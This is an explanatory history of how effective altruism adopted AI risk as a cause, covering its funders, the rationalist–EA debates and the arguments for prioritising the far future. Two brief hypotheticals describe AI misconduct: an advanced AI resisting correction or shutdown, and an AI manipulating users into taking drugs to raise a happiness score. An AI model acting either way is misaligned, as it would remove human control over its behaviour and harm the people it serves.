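# How effective altruism took up AI risk, and who paid for the work

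## What effective altruism is and what AI risk means

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to find where money or work does the most good. It took shape between 2007 and 2011 around a few small organisations in the United States and England, and in those years most of its donors gave to charities for the global poor. The movement has since become the main source of philanthropic money for work on AI risk, which is the risk that advanced artificial intelligence causes a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction or lasting loss of human control.

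### The first organisations

GiveWell began with eight friends who worked in finance and wanted to give to charity, but could find almost no public information about what different charities achieved. They asked private foundations to share what they had learned, and the foundations refused. In 2007, according to GiveWell's *Our Story*, two of them, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, left their jobs, raised $300,000 from former co-workers and began researching charities full-time. GiveWell compares charities by what a further donation to each would achieve, and often expresses the result as the cost of saving one life.

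Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher influenced by the ethicist Peter Singer, decided in 2009 to donate a large part of his income to effective charities. Several friends wanted to do the same, so that November Ord and a fellow philosopher, William MacAskill, launched a society for them called Giving What We Can. It had 23 founding members, according to Giving What We Can (2024), and 64 members within a year. Members pledge at least 10% of their income to the organisations they believe are most cost-effective.

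The third organisation, 80,000 Hours, applied the same question to careers. In February 2011, MacAskill and Benjamin Todd gave a lecture on which jobs do the most good. Several people in the audience changed their career plans, and several asked the speakers to start an organisation. The name refers to the number of hours in a career of 40 years, working 50 weeks a year and 40 hours a week. The organisation offers free guides, a podcast, a job board and individual advice. Its priorities have followed those of the wider movement. It has ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, and since early 2025 it has put most of its effort into helping people work on it.

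### Earning to give

80,000 Hours first drew press attention for the idea of earning to give, which means taking a higher-paying job than one otherwise would and donating a large part of the extra income, typically 20 to 50% of the total salary. 80,000 Hours' *Earning to give* uses the example of Jeff Kaufman, a software engineer at Google. In its figures, an engineer earns $250,000 and the head of a nonprofit earns $65,000, so an engineer who donates half the salary keeps $125,000 and can pay for almost two nonprofit heads. 80,000 Hours notes that this works only if the charity has good candidates it could not otherwise afford.

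By the end of 2022 Kaufman and his wife, Julia Wise, had given about $2 million over 13 years, roughly half of it to charities that GiveWell recommended. Kaufman estimated that this half had saved about 200 lives, at $5,000 per life. He had by then left Google to work on the early detection of pandemics, and expected to do more good that way.

Donors who earn to give can redirect their next donation if they change their minds about which problem is most pressing, whereas a malaria researcher cannot so easily redirect a career. This advantage mattered a good deal for what came later. The standard objection to earning to give is that a lucrative job may do harm that the donations do not undo. 80,000 Hours once featured Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, as an example of someone earning to give. Since FTX collapsed in 2022, 80,000 Hours has acknowledged feeling ashamed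 of promoting him, and it recommends earning to give only in jobs that are neutral or good for society.

### A definition that leaves the cause open

The movement got its name almost by accident. In December 2011, according to the *Timeline of effective altruism*, leaders and associates of Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours voted to call their planned parent organisation the "Centre for Effective Altruism". *The Definition of Effective Altruism* (MacAskill, 2019) lists the seventeen people who took part and gives the closest thing to an official definition. It defines effective altruism as both research into how to do the most good with a given amount of resources and the effort to act on the findings. "Good" provisionally means wellbeing, with everyone's counting equally.

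The definition does not require anyone to give anything. In a 2015 survey of the movement's leaders, 80% opposed including a duty to sacrifice in it. Members at large seem to feel the duty more strongly. In a 2017 survey, 56.5% of respondents regarded effective altruism as an obligation and 37.7% as an opportunity, but anyone could answer, so the result is only suggestive.

People disagree about whether effective altruism amounts to utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most wellbeing. *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* (Campos and Schiff) describes the movement as rooted in that theory. MacAskill (2017), in *Effective Altruism*, argues that most moral views give some weight to helping others, and that effective altruism neither obliges people to maximise the good at all times nor permits them to violate moral constraints to do so. He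 is right about the definition, but in practice utilitarian habits of weighing outcomes have shaped where the money goes. Alexander Berger, chief executive of Coefficient Giving, the largest funder in this history, explained its early interest in AI this way in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026): "a low probability, but a really big outcome".

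Effective altruists use the term cause prioritisation for choosing which problem to work on, as opposed to choosing between charities that work on the same problem. They usually compare problems by how many individuals each one affects and how deeply, how much money it already attracts, and how far more money would help. Coefficient Giving (2025) has made this assessment for lead poisoning. Lead contributes to around a million deaths a year, similar to the toll of tuberculosis or malaria, but philanthropists gave only $10–15 million a year to address it before a dedicated fund opened in 2024. Lead exposure can also be reduced. After Bangladesh's food regulator acted against contaminated turmeric, a follow-up study found that blood lead levels had fallen by roughly 30%.

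No such follow-up study is possible for a catastrophe that has never happened. But MacAskill's definition counts theoretical models and careful argument as evidence alongside data, and MacAskill gives the probability of human extinction over the next two centuries as an example of a question that no randomised trial can settle. This broad view of evidence allowed a movement known for measuring results to spend heavily on a danger that nobody can measure directly. Longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time, gave many members another reason to do so. However, Campos and Schiff point out that if some of the feared harms can only appear in the future, funders have little evidence of whether their strategy is working.

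### The worry about AI

Several companies are trying to build AI systems that outperform people at every intellectual task. Nobody has a fully reliable way to ensure that such a system pursues the goals its makers intend. If a system more capable than people acted on its own and pursued even a slightly different goal, it might prevent people from correcting it or switching it off, and they might never regain control. Someone could also cause a disaster deliberately by using AI to develop a biological weapon or attack the computer networks that power and banking depend on, and in the worst cases, loss of control or misuse would kill everyone.

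Critics consider these scenarios speculative. Many researchers in the related field of AI ethics focus on harms such as discrimination and surveillance. They have shared some aims with the people worried about extinction, but have also competed with them for attention. The first people to organise around the fear of extinction came largely from what is now the rationalist community, the network around the blogs Overcoming Bias and LessWrong, whose members are concerned with clear thinking.

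People in the field use "AI safety" for work meant to reduce the risk, and "capabilities" for what AI systems can do. Capabilities research makes systems more powerful, whether or not it makes them safer. The same experiment can make systems both safer and more powerful, which is why some of the grants and investments in this history remain controversial.

### How money reaches a project

The most heavily used funding route has four stages. The donors are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Their foundation, Good Ventures, holds the money they plan to give. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, investigates possible recipients and recommends grants. The recipient, or grantee, then spends the money. One grantee is 80,000 Hours, whose biggest funder is Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving stayed separate from Good Ventures so that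 it could also advise other donors, who provided over $200 million of the more than $1 billion it directed across all causes in 2025 (Berger 2026, *2025 Letter from the CEO*).

Money can also pass through intermediaries before it reaches a recipient. Some funders pool money from several donors. Others use regranting, in which chosen individuals get a budget from which to recommend grants. Much of the money also goes to field-building, which means funding fellowships, institutes and career programmes to train researchers and build institutions in a subject, rather than paying for one particular result.

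All these transfers are grants. A grant may carry conditions, but it gives the funder no share in the recipient and no claim on its profits. An investor, by contrast, buys part of a company and may sell it later for more. AI companies have received both kinds of money. Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and executives of FTX and its sister trading firm led a large investment round in Anthropic in 2022.

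Some totals for this kind of giving count money committed and others count money paid, so they are easy to misread. A funder that approves a five-year grant commits the whole sum that day but may pay it in yearly instalments. Pledges by individuals are even less firm. Giving What We Can's *Announcing our 2026 strategy* (2026) reports that the organisation has reached 10,000 pledgers but can see the donations of only about 30% of them. It has weak evidence that a large proportion of the others are falling short of their pledges, and weaker, anecdotal evidence that many give without recording their donations.

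In the most extreme case, which is recent, Anthropic's seven co-founders have said they will give away 80% of their shares in the company. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) values those shares at $112 billion at the stock market offering price. This is a statement of intent, and the amount given will depend on the share price. Many Anthropic employees, who may also give, cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027.

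Adding up different organisations' totals can also count the same dollar more than once. For example, GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) announces support from Coefficient Giving, and both organisations could reasonably include that money in their totals for the year.

Money may also stay for years in a donor-advised fund. The donor gives cash or shares to a charity that runs such accounts and can never take them back. In the United States, the donor can claim a tax deduction straight away and recommend later which charities should receive the money. The charity that runs the account legally owns the money but normally follows the donor's advice. The donor has therefore given the money away before any research group or clinic receives it.

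### The main funders

Individuals paid for the earliest work on AI risk. The *Timeline of AI safety* names two key funders of the period from 2000 to 2012: the investor Peter Thiel, and Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who built Skype. The larger or better-known sources since then are:

- Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which recommends grants on AI risk, global health, farm animal welfare and other causes, mostly with money from Good Ventures.
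- The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which since 2019 has organised the giving of Jaan Tallinn.
- The Long-Term Future Fund, which opened in 2017 and makes small grants, many of them to individuals.
- Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors and also runs funds of its own.
- The FTX Future Fund, which gave away money from the founders of FTX during 2022 and closed when the exchange failed.
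- The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI and, as Fortune (2026) reported in March, pledged to grant $1 billion within a year across all its causes.
- The founders and staff of Anthropic, whose giving has mostly still to happen.

### Turning points, 2000 to 2026

- July 2000: Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins found the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI.
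- 2005: The philosopher Nick Bostrom founds the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford to study threats to human survival.
- 2007: Karnofsky and Hassenfeld start GiveWell.
- November 2009: Ord and MacAskill launch Giving What We Can.
- 2011: 80,000 Hours begins, and in December the movement gets its name.
- 2016: Open Philanthropy, then still a project within GiveWell, makes AI risk a focus area.
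- 2017: Open Philanthropy makes its grant to OpenAI and, in June, separates from GiveWell.
- 2019: The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group at Georgetown University, opens with $55 million over five years from Open Philanthropy.
- 2021: Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and several other former OpenAI employees found Anthropic.
- 2022: The FTX Future Fund starts giving; FTX collapses in November, shortly before OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
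- 18 November 2025: Open Philanthropy becomes Coefficient Giving.
- 19 November 2026: Anthropic's shares begin trading on the Nasdaq, after an offering that raised a record $81.3 billion according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

A year after Giving What We Can launched, its members had pledged a total of $21 million, for all causes and over their whole lives. Coefficient Giving, a single funder, expects to commit more than $1 billion to AI safety, security and field-building in 2026, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). The comparison understates the growth in AI funding, because the early pledges were spread over decades and few donors had AI in mind.

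## How effective altruists and rationalists came together around AI risk

In 2006 the people who worried about AI and the people who would soon start comparing charities had separate organisations and mostly separate concerns. By 2015 they went to the same conferences, and several had worked for both groups. They met mainly in Oxford and the San Francisco Bay Area, and held much of their debate on public blogs that are still online.

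### The Singularity Institute and its readers

According to the *Timeline of AI safety*, the Singularity Institute's original stated mission, from 2000 to 2006, was to create a "Friendly", self-improving AI, and it turned to reducing the danger from unfriendly AIs only afterwards. Eliezer Yudkowsky, its main thinker, used "Friendly" for an AI whose goals are compatible with what people want. He believed that an AI much more intelligent than people would be fatal unless its designers took great care over its goals.

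Yudkowsky found his readers through Overcoming Bias, a group blog that opened in November 2006. The timeline credits the economist Robin Hanson with starting it, while Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, counts it among the projects of that Oxford institute, where Hanson was a research associate. So the blog connected Oxford with the rationalists from the beginning. In November 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky began a long debate there about how suddenly AI might overtake people. Hanson opened it with a post on companies that use their tools to make better tools. LessWrong grew out of Yudkowsky's essays on reasoning, known as the Sequences.

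The institute also ran an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, and in 2012 it was spinning off the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which teaches people to reason better. Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel about rationality attracted mathematicians and programmers. Luke Muehlhauser, who joined in September 2011 and soon became executive director, explained this recruiting by saying that a serious research team would need a few million dollars a year and some exceptional mathematicians who cared about the problem, and that the institute had neither. The institute renamed itself MIRI in 2013.

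### Oxford

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) opened in 2005 with money from James Martin, an information technology entrepreneur. Its director, Nick Bostrom, and one of his first recruits, Anders Sandberg, had both belonged to the Extropians, an online community of people who hoped to radically improve human bodies and lifespans. For several years FHI had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, and it spent much of its time on the ethics of human enhancement, partly because grants required it.

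FHI's focus shifted gradually to AI. Yudkowsky spoke at FHI's 2008 conference on global catastrophes. In 2009 Bostrom began a book on existential risk, meaning threats that could end humanity or permanently destroy its potential, and the chapter on AI outgrew the rest. FHI held its first conference on AI in January 2011, circulated an early manuscript of the book there, and hired two technical safety researchers over the next two years.

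Toby Ord, a co-founder of Giving What We Can and a senior researcher at FHI, connected FHI with effective altruism more directly than anyone else. In an early paper, he compared health programmes in poor countries and found that their cost-effectiveness varied so much that a careless choice could forfeit 99% of the possible benefit. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, he applied the same concern with priorities to human survival.

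Sandberg recalls that effective altruists took up existential risk from FHI, and that FHI, under their influence, began choosing research topics by where its work would change the outcome most. FHI and the Centre for Effective Altruism also jointly ran the Global Priorities Project, which worked on how governments should set priorities and handle risks from new technology. In later years FHI shared offices with several other groups working on the long-term future. Open Philanthropy granted £1.5 million for that space through Effective Ventures Foundation, then the legal home of the Centre for Effective Altruism.

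### Karnofsky turns the institute down

In America, the two sides first met through GiveWell, a charity evaluator whose followers kept asking what it thought of a charity called the Singularity Institute. Holden Karnofsky replied in June 2010 in GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010). He had been reading LessWrong and Overcoming Bias, and he liked how many people there thought hard about doing as much good as possible. He believed AI carried enormous risks and that it was a shame to laugh the subject off, but he did not think the institute was a strong opportunity for donors.

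Nick Beckstead, a young philosopher who would later work at FHI, challenged him in the comments. Beckstead noted that a vote in an American swing state has perhaps a one in 10 million chance of deciding a presidential election, yet nobody calls voting a swindle. If a project had the same chance of reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point, it would reduce the risk by only one in a billion on average, but might still be worth paying for because so many lives are at stake.

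Karnofsky answered that he was comfortable with small probabilities he could trust, and would pay to avert a one in a billion chance of a billion deaths. He struggled with stories so poorly grounded that he could not assign them any probability, but with stakes so large that they seemed to compel him to pay anyway. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. It also bothered him that the arguments for existential risk charities would have sounded equally good whatever the facts about the world or the charity.

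Karnofsky kept investigating the institute. When he interviewed its staff, they told him about a plan, largely unrelated to AI, to assemble an expert panel on confusing subjects such as nutrition (Karnofsky, 2011). He and Jaan Tallinn, by then a supporter of the institute, also discussed what useful safety research might look like (Tallinn and Karnofsky, 2011). Tallinn suggested "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut an AI down if it departed from expected behaviour. Karnofsky compared some of the institute's work to designing Facebook before the internet was in use.

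### The 2012 critique

On 11 May 2012 Karnofsky published his full assessment, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, on LessWrong. He still did not recommend the institute, and he now thought that its approach, if it had any effect, would make a catastrophe more likely.

Karnofsky began with the institute's central goal. He put the chance of disaster above 90% even if the institute built an AI far more intelligent than people, with a formal argument that its goals were Friendly, and 100 of the world's ablest experts had checked the argument. The argument might contain a mistake, or the values it protected might prove catastrophic, and nobody would have tested the system first. In his experience, complex plans without feedback usually fail.

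He also thought the institute had overlooked a safer design. Google Maps calculates the best route and displays it, and the driver decides whether to follow it. Karnofsky called software like this a tool. An agent also calculates which action would maximise some quantity given the available data, but then carries it out. He saw no reason why a very powerful AI could not run as a tool, with no motive to trick anyone, and he thought it might even help people design a safe agent. In his view, the institute simply assumed that advanced AI would be an agent.

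Finally, he doubted the institute's scenario, in which a general AI arrives in a single jump. He thought specialised systems might instead improve steadily and change the world so much that any theory written beforehand would be useless. He saw a more than 90% chance that the distinction between Friendly and unfriendly goals would prove meaningless or unimportant.

The rest of the critique was about the institute's competence. It had few impressive endorsements, and Karnofsky suspected that even Peter Thiel, its best-known backer, did not share its specific views. Its supporters believed they were unusually rational, but he could find no achievements to support this. In 2009 someone had stolen $118,803 from the institute, more than a fifth of that year's budget. He advised donors who cared about existential risk to put their money in a donor-advised fund and wait for a better option. He considered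 the cause itself promising, and GiveWell planned to investigate it.

### The replies

Muehlhauser had read a draft and agreed beforehand that each complaint was either correct or one the institute had never clearly answered. Yudkowsky replied to the suggestion about tools by arguing that finding a route is a small, well-defined problem, but a general AI would face far too many possible actions to check them all. Its makers would have to give it methods for searching among them, and the quality and safety of its advice would depend on those methods. People could not easily check the advice, either. If the system proposed a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, nobody could confirm by inspection that the protein would fold as predicted.

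Instructing the system to please its users would make matters worse, because a system that scored plans by how happy the user ended up might try to persuade the user to take drugs. Yudkowsky concluded that a safe tool would require much the same expertise as a safe agent. He also challenged Karnofsky's figure of 90%, asking how anyone could know in advance that the best experts would miss something.

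Muehlhauser added that developers would have an incentive to build agents because agents are more powerful than tools. Even if six teams carefully built tools, a seventh might build an agent. He was right, as AI companies now sell agents as well as systems that only answer questions. Karnofsky has so far been closer to right about how the technology would develop, because it has come through a long series of working products that people could test and correct.

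The institute's leaders largely accepted the criticism of its management. In the comments under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Yudkowsky admitted that he had never had the ability to run the organisation. Muehlhauser, who had no management experience, had solved most problems by reading expert advice and asking people who had solved them before. When he phoned the institute's advisers, most said that nobody there had ever asked for their advice. Yudkowsky explained under Muehlhauser's *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute* (2012) that the board had reported the theft even though it expected donors to punish the institute for doing so.

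Karnofsky had promised to consider up to 50,000 words of official response. Muehlhauser designated three pieces, totaling 13,940 words, but they did not change Karnofsky's recommendation. The replies presented the institute as a home for experts on every aspect of AI risk, and Karnofsky thought such a broad mission called for stronger evidence of exceptional ability. He also rejected the premise that reducing existential risk should dominate all other charitable aims.

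### The Summit, the book and the conference

In 2013 GiveWell moved from New York to San Francisco, across the bay from MIRI's base in Berkeley, and effective altruists held the Effective Altruism Summit in the area. That October, Karnofsky questioned MIRI's leaders again. Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) records him asking what individual researchers were doing.

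They met again the following January. In the transcript, *01-16-2014 conversation between Luke Muehlhauser, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Holden Karnofsky* (2014), Yudkowsky said that most of what he knew about Karnofsky's views on existential risk came from the Summit. Karnofsky drew human progress on a whiteboard as a line that stays flat for most of history and then shoots upwards. He argued that any disaster that knocked the line down might keep it down, so there was little point in separating disasters that kill everyone from other global catastrophes. Yudkowsky replied that a 90% chance of losing the whole future is ninety times worse than a 1% chance. He also expected the decisive event to be unprecedented, such as an AI that improves itself, whereas Karnofsky's line depended on progress continuing much as before.

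Bostrom's book, *Superintelligence*, came out later that year. In it, he argued that high intelligence does not guarantee good goals, and that AI systems with very different goals would probably behave in similarly dangerous ways unless their designers prevented it. Karnofsky had complained in 2012 that the institute's arguments were too vague to refute, and critics now had a single, careful statement to answer. The book became a bestseller. Ough reports in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that Elon Musk and Bill Gates publicly praised *Superintelligence*, and that Sam Altman, who would soon help found OpenAI, called it the best thing he had seen on AI risk.

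In 2015 EA Global, the conference that succeeded the Summit, included a panel on AI. Dylan Matthews, a journalist who had written some of the best-liked articles about the movement, came away worried by AI's prominence there. *A response to Matthews on AI risk* summarises his complaints that work on AI risk was self-serving and self-defeating, and that it depended on Pascal's mugging. The last was an objection Karnofsky had made to one small charity in 2010, and Matthews now applied it to the whole movement.

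### Persuasion or friendship

Neither community has a membership list. The closest substitutes are surveys that LessWrong readers and effective altruists have run among themselves, open to anyone who sees the link. These surveys can show that many people identify with both communities, but they are unreliable for estimating what share of effective altruists came from LessWrong, because a link posted on LessWrong attracts LessWrong readers and the most committed members are the most likely to finish a long questionnaire. The leaders' careers and conversations are better documented, though they may not be typical.

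Some people see the merger as a case of persuasion, and the blogs contain a good deal of evidence for that view. Both communities rewarded open disagreement. LessWrong readers admired Karnofsky's attack on their favourite charity, and one commenter wrote that the institute desperately needed to hire someone like him. Karnofsky had read most of the Sequences and had talked at length with both sceptics and supporters. He changed his mind slowly, making AI a major priority only in 2016. *Superintelligence* impressed readers who had no social connection to Berkeley or Oxford.

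Others think that friendship and shared living did much to bring the two groups together. The Singularity Institute housed its visiting fellows together, first in a house and later in rented apartments in Berkeley. One commenter who knew the programme recalled that it scored fellows partly on the approval their LessWrong posts received. Ough recounts that in Oxford, Bostrom and Sandberg lodged with Derek Parfit, the moral philosopher whose work Beckstead had cited to Karnofsky in 2010. People also moved between organisations within the circle. Muehlhauser left MIRI for GiveWell in 2015, and by 2016 Beckstead was working on AI risk alongside Karnofsky. When Open Philanthropy made its grant to OpenAI in 2017, it disclosed that Karnofsky shared a house with two OpenAI researchers, one of them his future brother-in-law.

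Karnofsky's history counts against the simplest version of this second view. He had liked these people since 2010, yet he declined to recommend their charity that year and again in 2012, and was still arguing with them in 2014. Friendship probably did more to keep the conversation going than to change his mind. Few charities that GiveWell turned down are likely to have had four years of its founder's attention, and someone with an equally good case about another neglected danger, but no friends in Berkeley or Oxford, would have struggled to get much of his time.

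## The arguments for the far future and how priorities moved

The argument that led many effective altruists to rank AI risk above malaria is older than their movement. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Nick Bostrom considered how many people might live if humanity settled the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. He estimated that it contains about ten trillion stars. If each could support ten billion people, every second of delay in settling the supercluster would mean the loss of more than ten trillion potential lives.

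Bostrom concluded that utilitarians should put safety ahead of developing technology as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades would lose very little of the future's potential value, while extinction would lose all of it. He calculated that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. The paper was about how much was at stake and did not single out AI. Yudkowsky, and later Bostrom in *Superintelligence*, argued that AI was a likely way to lose that future.

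### From a large future to a ranking of causes

Nick Beckstead, who had challenged Karnofsky on GiveWell's blog in 2010, turned the idea into a doctoral thesis, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013). He began from the premise that humanity may survive for millions, billions or even trillions of years. If so, he argued, the expected value of the future (the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, all added together) is astronomically great. He also argued that some things people could do now would change the course of that future by more than a ridiculously small amount. He concluded that what matters most is doing what is best for the path our descendants take.

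The argument that a long future would be enormously valuable depends on several moral assumptions. Additional good lives must make the world better, and a good life must count equally whenever someone lives it. The value of one period must not depend much on what happens in other periods. A 1% chance of saving 100 people must be worth as much as saving one person for certain.

To put AI ahead of other dangers, a donor also needs to believe that AI is a large part of the risk and that money can reduce it. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at one in six. He gave AI with the wrong goals a one in ten chance of causing one, compared with one in 1,000 for nuclear war and one in a million for an asteroid or comet. These were his own judgements, and no data could settle them. Ord also tried to show that the cause doesn't depend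 on utilitarianism, arguing for example that people owe it to past generations to hand on what they inherited.

*The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) gives the most careful version of the argument. Strong longtermism goes further than ordinary longtermism and holds that the most important feature of what people do today is its effect on the far future, meaning everything after about the next 100 years. Greaves and MacAskill argue that when society decides how to spend money, or individuals choose donations and careers, every option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and most of its benefit comes in the far future.

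They defend this by comparing two estimates. They use bed nets, which save a life for about $4,000, to estimate the most good money can do in the near future. They then estimate how many people might live in the far future. If humanity stays on Earth and lasts about as long as a typical mammal species, there will be around 100 trillion future lives. If digital minds spread across the Milky Way, there could be 10⁴⁵. The largest scenarios dominate any average of these figures. Even a 0.01% chance that biological humans fill the galaxy adds 10³² lives to the expected total.

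MacAskill took a gentler version to the general public in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). He argued that future people count, that there could be a great many of them, and that people today can make their lives better. The book also discussed at length the danger that bad values might become permanent. Its publicity campaign was big enough to draw criticism itself, and Salon (2022) presented marketing and brand management as crucial to the longtermist movement. MacAskill has since moved further from a focus on survival alone. *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) argues that a future in which humanity avoids catastrophe could still fall far short of what is possible.

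### Good done per extra dollar

Effective altruists had a general method for comparing causes, and AI risk scored well on it. It multiplies importance, tractability and neglectedness:

- Importance is the good done for each 1% of the problem solved.
- Tractability is the percentage of the problem solved for each 1% increase in resources.
- Neglectedness is the percentage increase in resources that one more dollar buys.

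The percentages cancel, leaving the good done per extra dollar. Neglectedness matters because funders usually take the best opportunities first. A million dollars is a 10% increase for a field that has $10 million, but only 0.1% for one that has $1 billion. AI risk looked especially attractive while hardly anyone funded it. If tractability stays the same, each extra dollar does less good as the field grows.

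Suppose a foundation has $1 million to give. The numbers in this example are invented, except for the $4,000 per life and the 100 trillion future lives. The foundation could buy bed nets, which would save 250 people, or fund work to reduce AI risk. Say AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction this century. Removing that risk would save 1 trillion lives on average, so solving 1% of the problem would save 10 billion. If the world already spends $1 billion on the problem, the grant would increase spending by 0.1%. Say each 1% increase solves 0.0001% of the problem.

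10 billion × 0.0001 × 0.1 = 100,000 lives

The AI grant is 400 times better than the nets, although it lowers the chance of extinction by only one in a billion. If we count only the 8 billion people alive today and change nothing else, the grant saves eight lives on average, and the nets save about 30 times as many.

### Objections and replies

The grant in this example will almost certainly change nothing, which raises Karnofsky's worry about Pascal's mugging again. Beckstead gave the problem two chapters. He showed that the simplest assumptions behind his thesis lead to what he called fanaticism, the view that any chance of an infinitely good outcome, however small, is better than any chance of a finite one. Capping how good an outcome can be avoids this, but people who accept a cap must become extremely averse to risk when things are already going very well. Beckstead had no solution and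 advised people to keep using their inconsistent principles "tastefully".

Greaves and MacAskill accept that their argument may depend on how people should treat very small probabilities. They reply that the probabilities are not so extreme for society as a whole, even if one donor's contribution is tiny. This is a good answer for AI. If Ord's one-in-ten estimate is even roughly right, the danger is not remote, and a donor is in much the same position as a voter in a large election. The reply works less well for the size of the future, because the largest estimates of future lives still depend on a small chance that humanity fills the galaxy.

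Another objection is that nobody can know what an action will do over thousands of years. A grant for AI safety might pay to train someone who goes on to make AI more dangerous. Philosophers call this problem cluelessness. Greaves and MacAskill answer that it affects ordinary charity too, since saving a child also changes who is born for centuries afterwards. They are right, but this does not justify ranking the AI safety grant above nets. Someone who considers the distant effects of both grants unknowable can still count the 250 lives that nets would save, and so has a reason to buy them. Longtermists therefore need at least one action whose effects will predictably last. Preventing extinction is their best candidate, because extinction is permanent.

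David Thorstad, a philosopher who formerly worked at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, attacks the assumption that humanity will have a long future once it survives this century. Suppose instead that every century carries the same risk of extinction, *r*, and that each century humanity survives is worth *v*. Surviving the present century is then worth *v* divided by *r*, because a high risk means few centuries to come. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* lowers the chance of extinction by *f* × *r*, so the benefit is:

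*f* × *r* × (*v* ÷ *r*) = *f* × *v*

Even removing all of this century's risk would be worth only one extra century, however dangerous the world is, because the level of risk cancels out of the calculation. With ten billion lives per century and Ord's one in six risk repeated every century, surviving the present one is worth 60 billion lives instead of 100 trillion. The hypothetical AI grant then saves 60 lives, so bed nets again save more.

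Longtermists usually reply that the present is a "time of perils". On this view, risk is high now because technology has advanced faster than people's ability to manage it, and it will fall once humanity matures or spreads to other planets. Thorstad answers that the risk would have to fall very low, fairly soon, and stay there for an enormously long time, and that nobody has given strong reasons to expect this. His arithmetic is correct, so the astronomical figures depend on the forecast that risk will fall this far and stay low. Many of the people who worry most about AI have their own reason to accept that forecast, because they predict that AI under good control, a technology nobody has built, could protect humanity from other dangers.

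Many people also reject the idea that creating happy people does good. On person-affecting views, an outcome is bad only if it is bad for someone, and people who never exist lose nothing. Bostrom considered this position in 2003 and wrote that sudden extinction would take an average of about 40 years of life from each of the six billion people then alive, a loss he placed on a similar scale to world poverty, hunger and disease. Someone with this view would treat extinction as very important, but not as the only thing that mattered. Bostrom added that if people already alive had even a small chance of vastly longer and better lives through new technology, they would have more to lose from extinction, but also a reason to want that technology quickly.

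Beckstead replied that person-affecting views face extreme difficulties and cannot plausibly defeat his argument. In *What does the future ask of us?*, Mogensen considers a more popular middle position, that there is no moral reason to create happy people but a strong reason not to create people whose lives would be miserable. Mogensen argues that the long-run future can still matter overwhelmingly on this view. But the aim would then be to prevent terrible futures, and money spent only on preventing extinction might not help with that.

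### The case for people alive now

A simpler argument for working on AI risk avoids most of these disputes. If advanced AI arrives within ten or twenty years, a catastrophe would kill most people now living, whereas hardly any of them will still be alive if it arrives in a hundred. As the predicted dates for advanced AI moved closer, more people argued that concern for those already alive was enough reason to work on the risk.

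Carl Shulman, a researcher long associated with FHI, put the case in terms of ordinary government policy in a 2021 interview with 80,000 Hours. American agencies assign a dollar value to each life a safety measure is expected to save. Counting only American lives, at $4 million each, and using Ord's one in six risk, Shulman argued that the government could justify spending up to $2.2 trillion to reduce the risk by one-hundredth.

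Charity has to meet a much higher standard, because nets save lives so cheaply. The $1 million grant for nets saves 250 people, or about one in every 32 million people alive. To save more, an AI grant of the same size would have to lower the chance of extinction within the lifetimes of people alive today by more than one in 32 million. For $1 billion, the required reduction is about 0.003 percentage points. The standard is a little higher if we count years of life, because nets mostly save young children. People who think $1 billion could reduce the risk by that much do not need longtermism to favour AI over malaria. Those who doubt it can appeal to the larger numbers only if they accept the disputed premises.

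### How members' priorities changed

Effective altruists have answered questions about causes in their own open survey since 2015. In 2022, respondents indicated how much they thought each listed cause "should be prioritized by EAs", on a five-point scale from giving it no resources to making it the top priority.

In 2015 global poverty was clearly the top cause. Rethink Priorities' *EAS2019 Cause Prioritization* reports that by 2019, 42% of respondents had changed their main cause since joining the movement. Of those, 57% had left global poverty and 54% had moved to the long-term future or existential risk. The later results come from Elsey and Moss (2024), *EA Survey*, and Pedersen and Moss (2025), *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*, which is the latest available.

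| Survey | Respondents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 1,687 who chose a top priority | Global poverty first, climate change second, AI risk third |
| 2022 | About 3,000 | Global poverty and AI risk highest, closely followed by biosecurity |
| 2023–24 supplement | About 600 | Average share of resources: global health 29.7%, AI risk 23.2%, farmed animals 18.7%, other existential risks 16.0% |
| 2024 | About 1,850 | AI risk level with global health; 35% made AI risk a top priority and 30% global health |

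The most involved members moved furthest toward longtermist causes. In 2022, 47% of highly engaged respondents gave their highest rating only to causes the researchers classed as longtermist, and 13% only to near-term human causes such as global health. Among less engaged respondents, 26% favoured the longtermist causes and 31% the near-term ones. The highly engaged also grew from 44% of respondents in 2019 to 55% in 2022, so some of the apparent change came from a change in who answered the survey.

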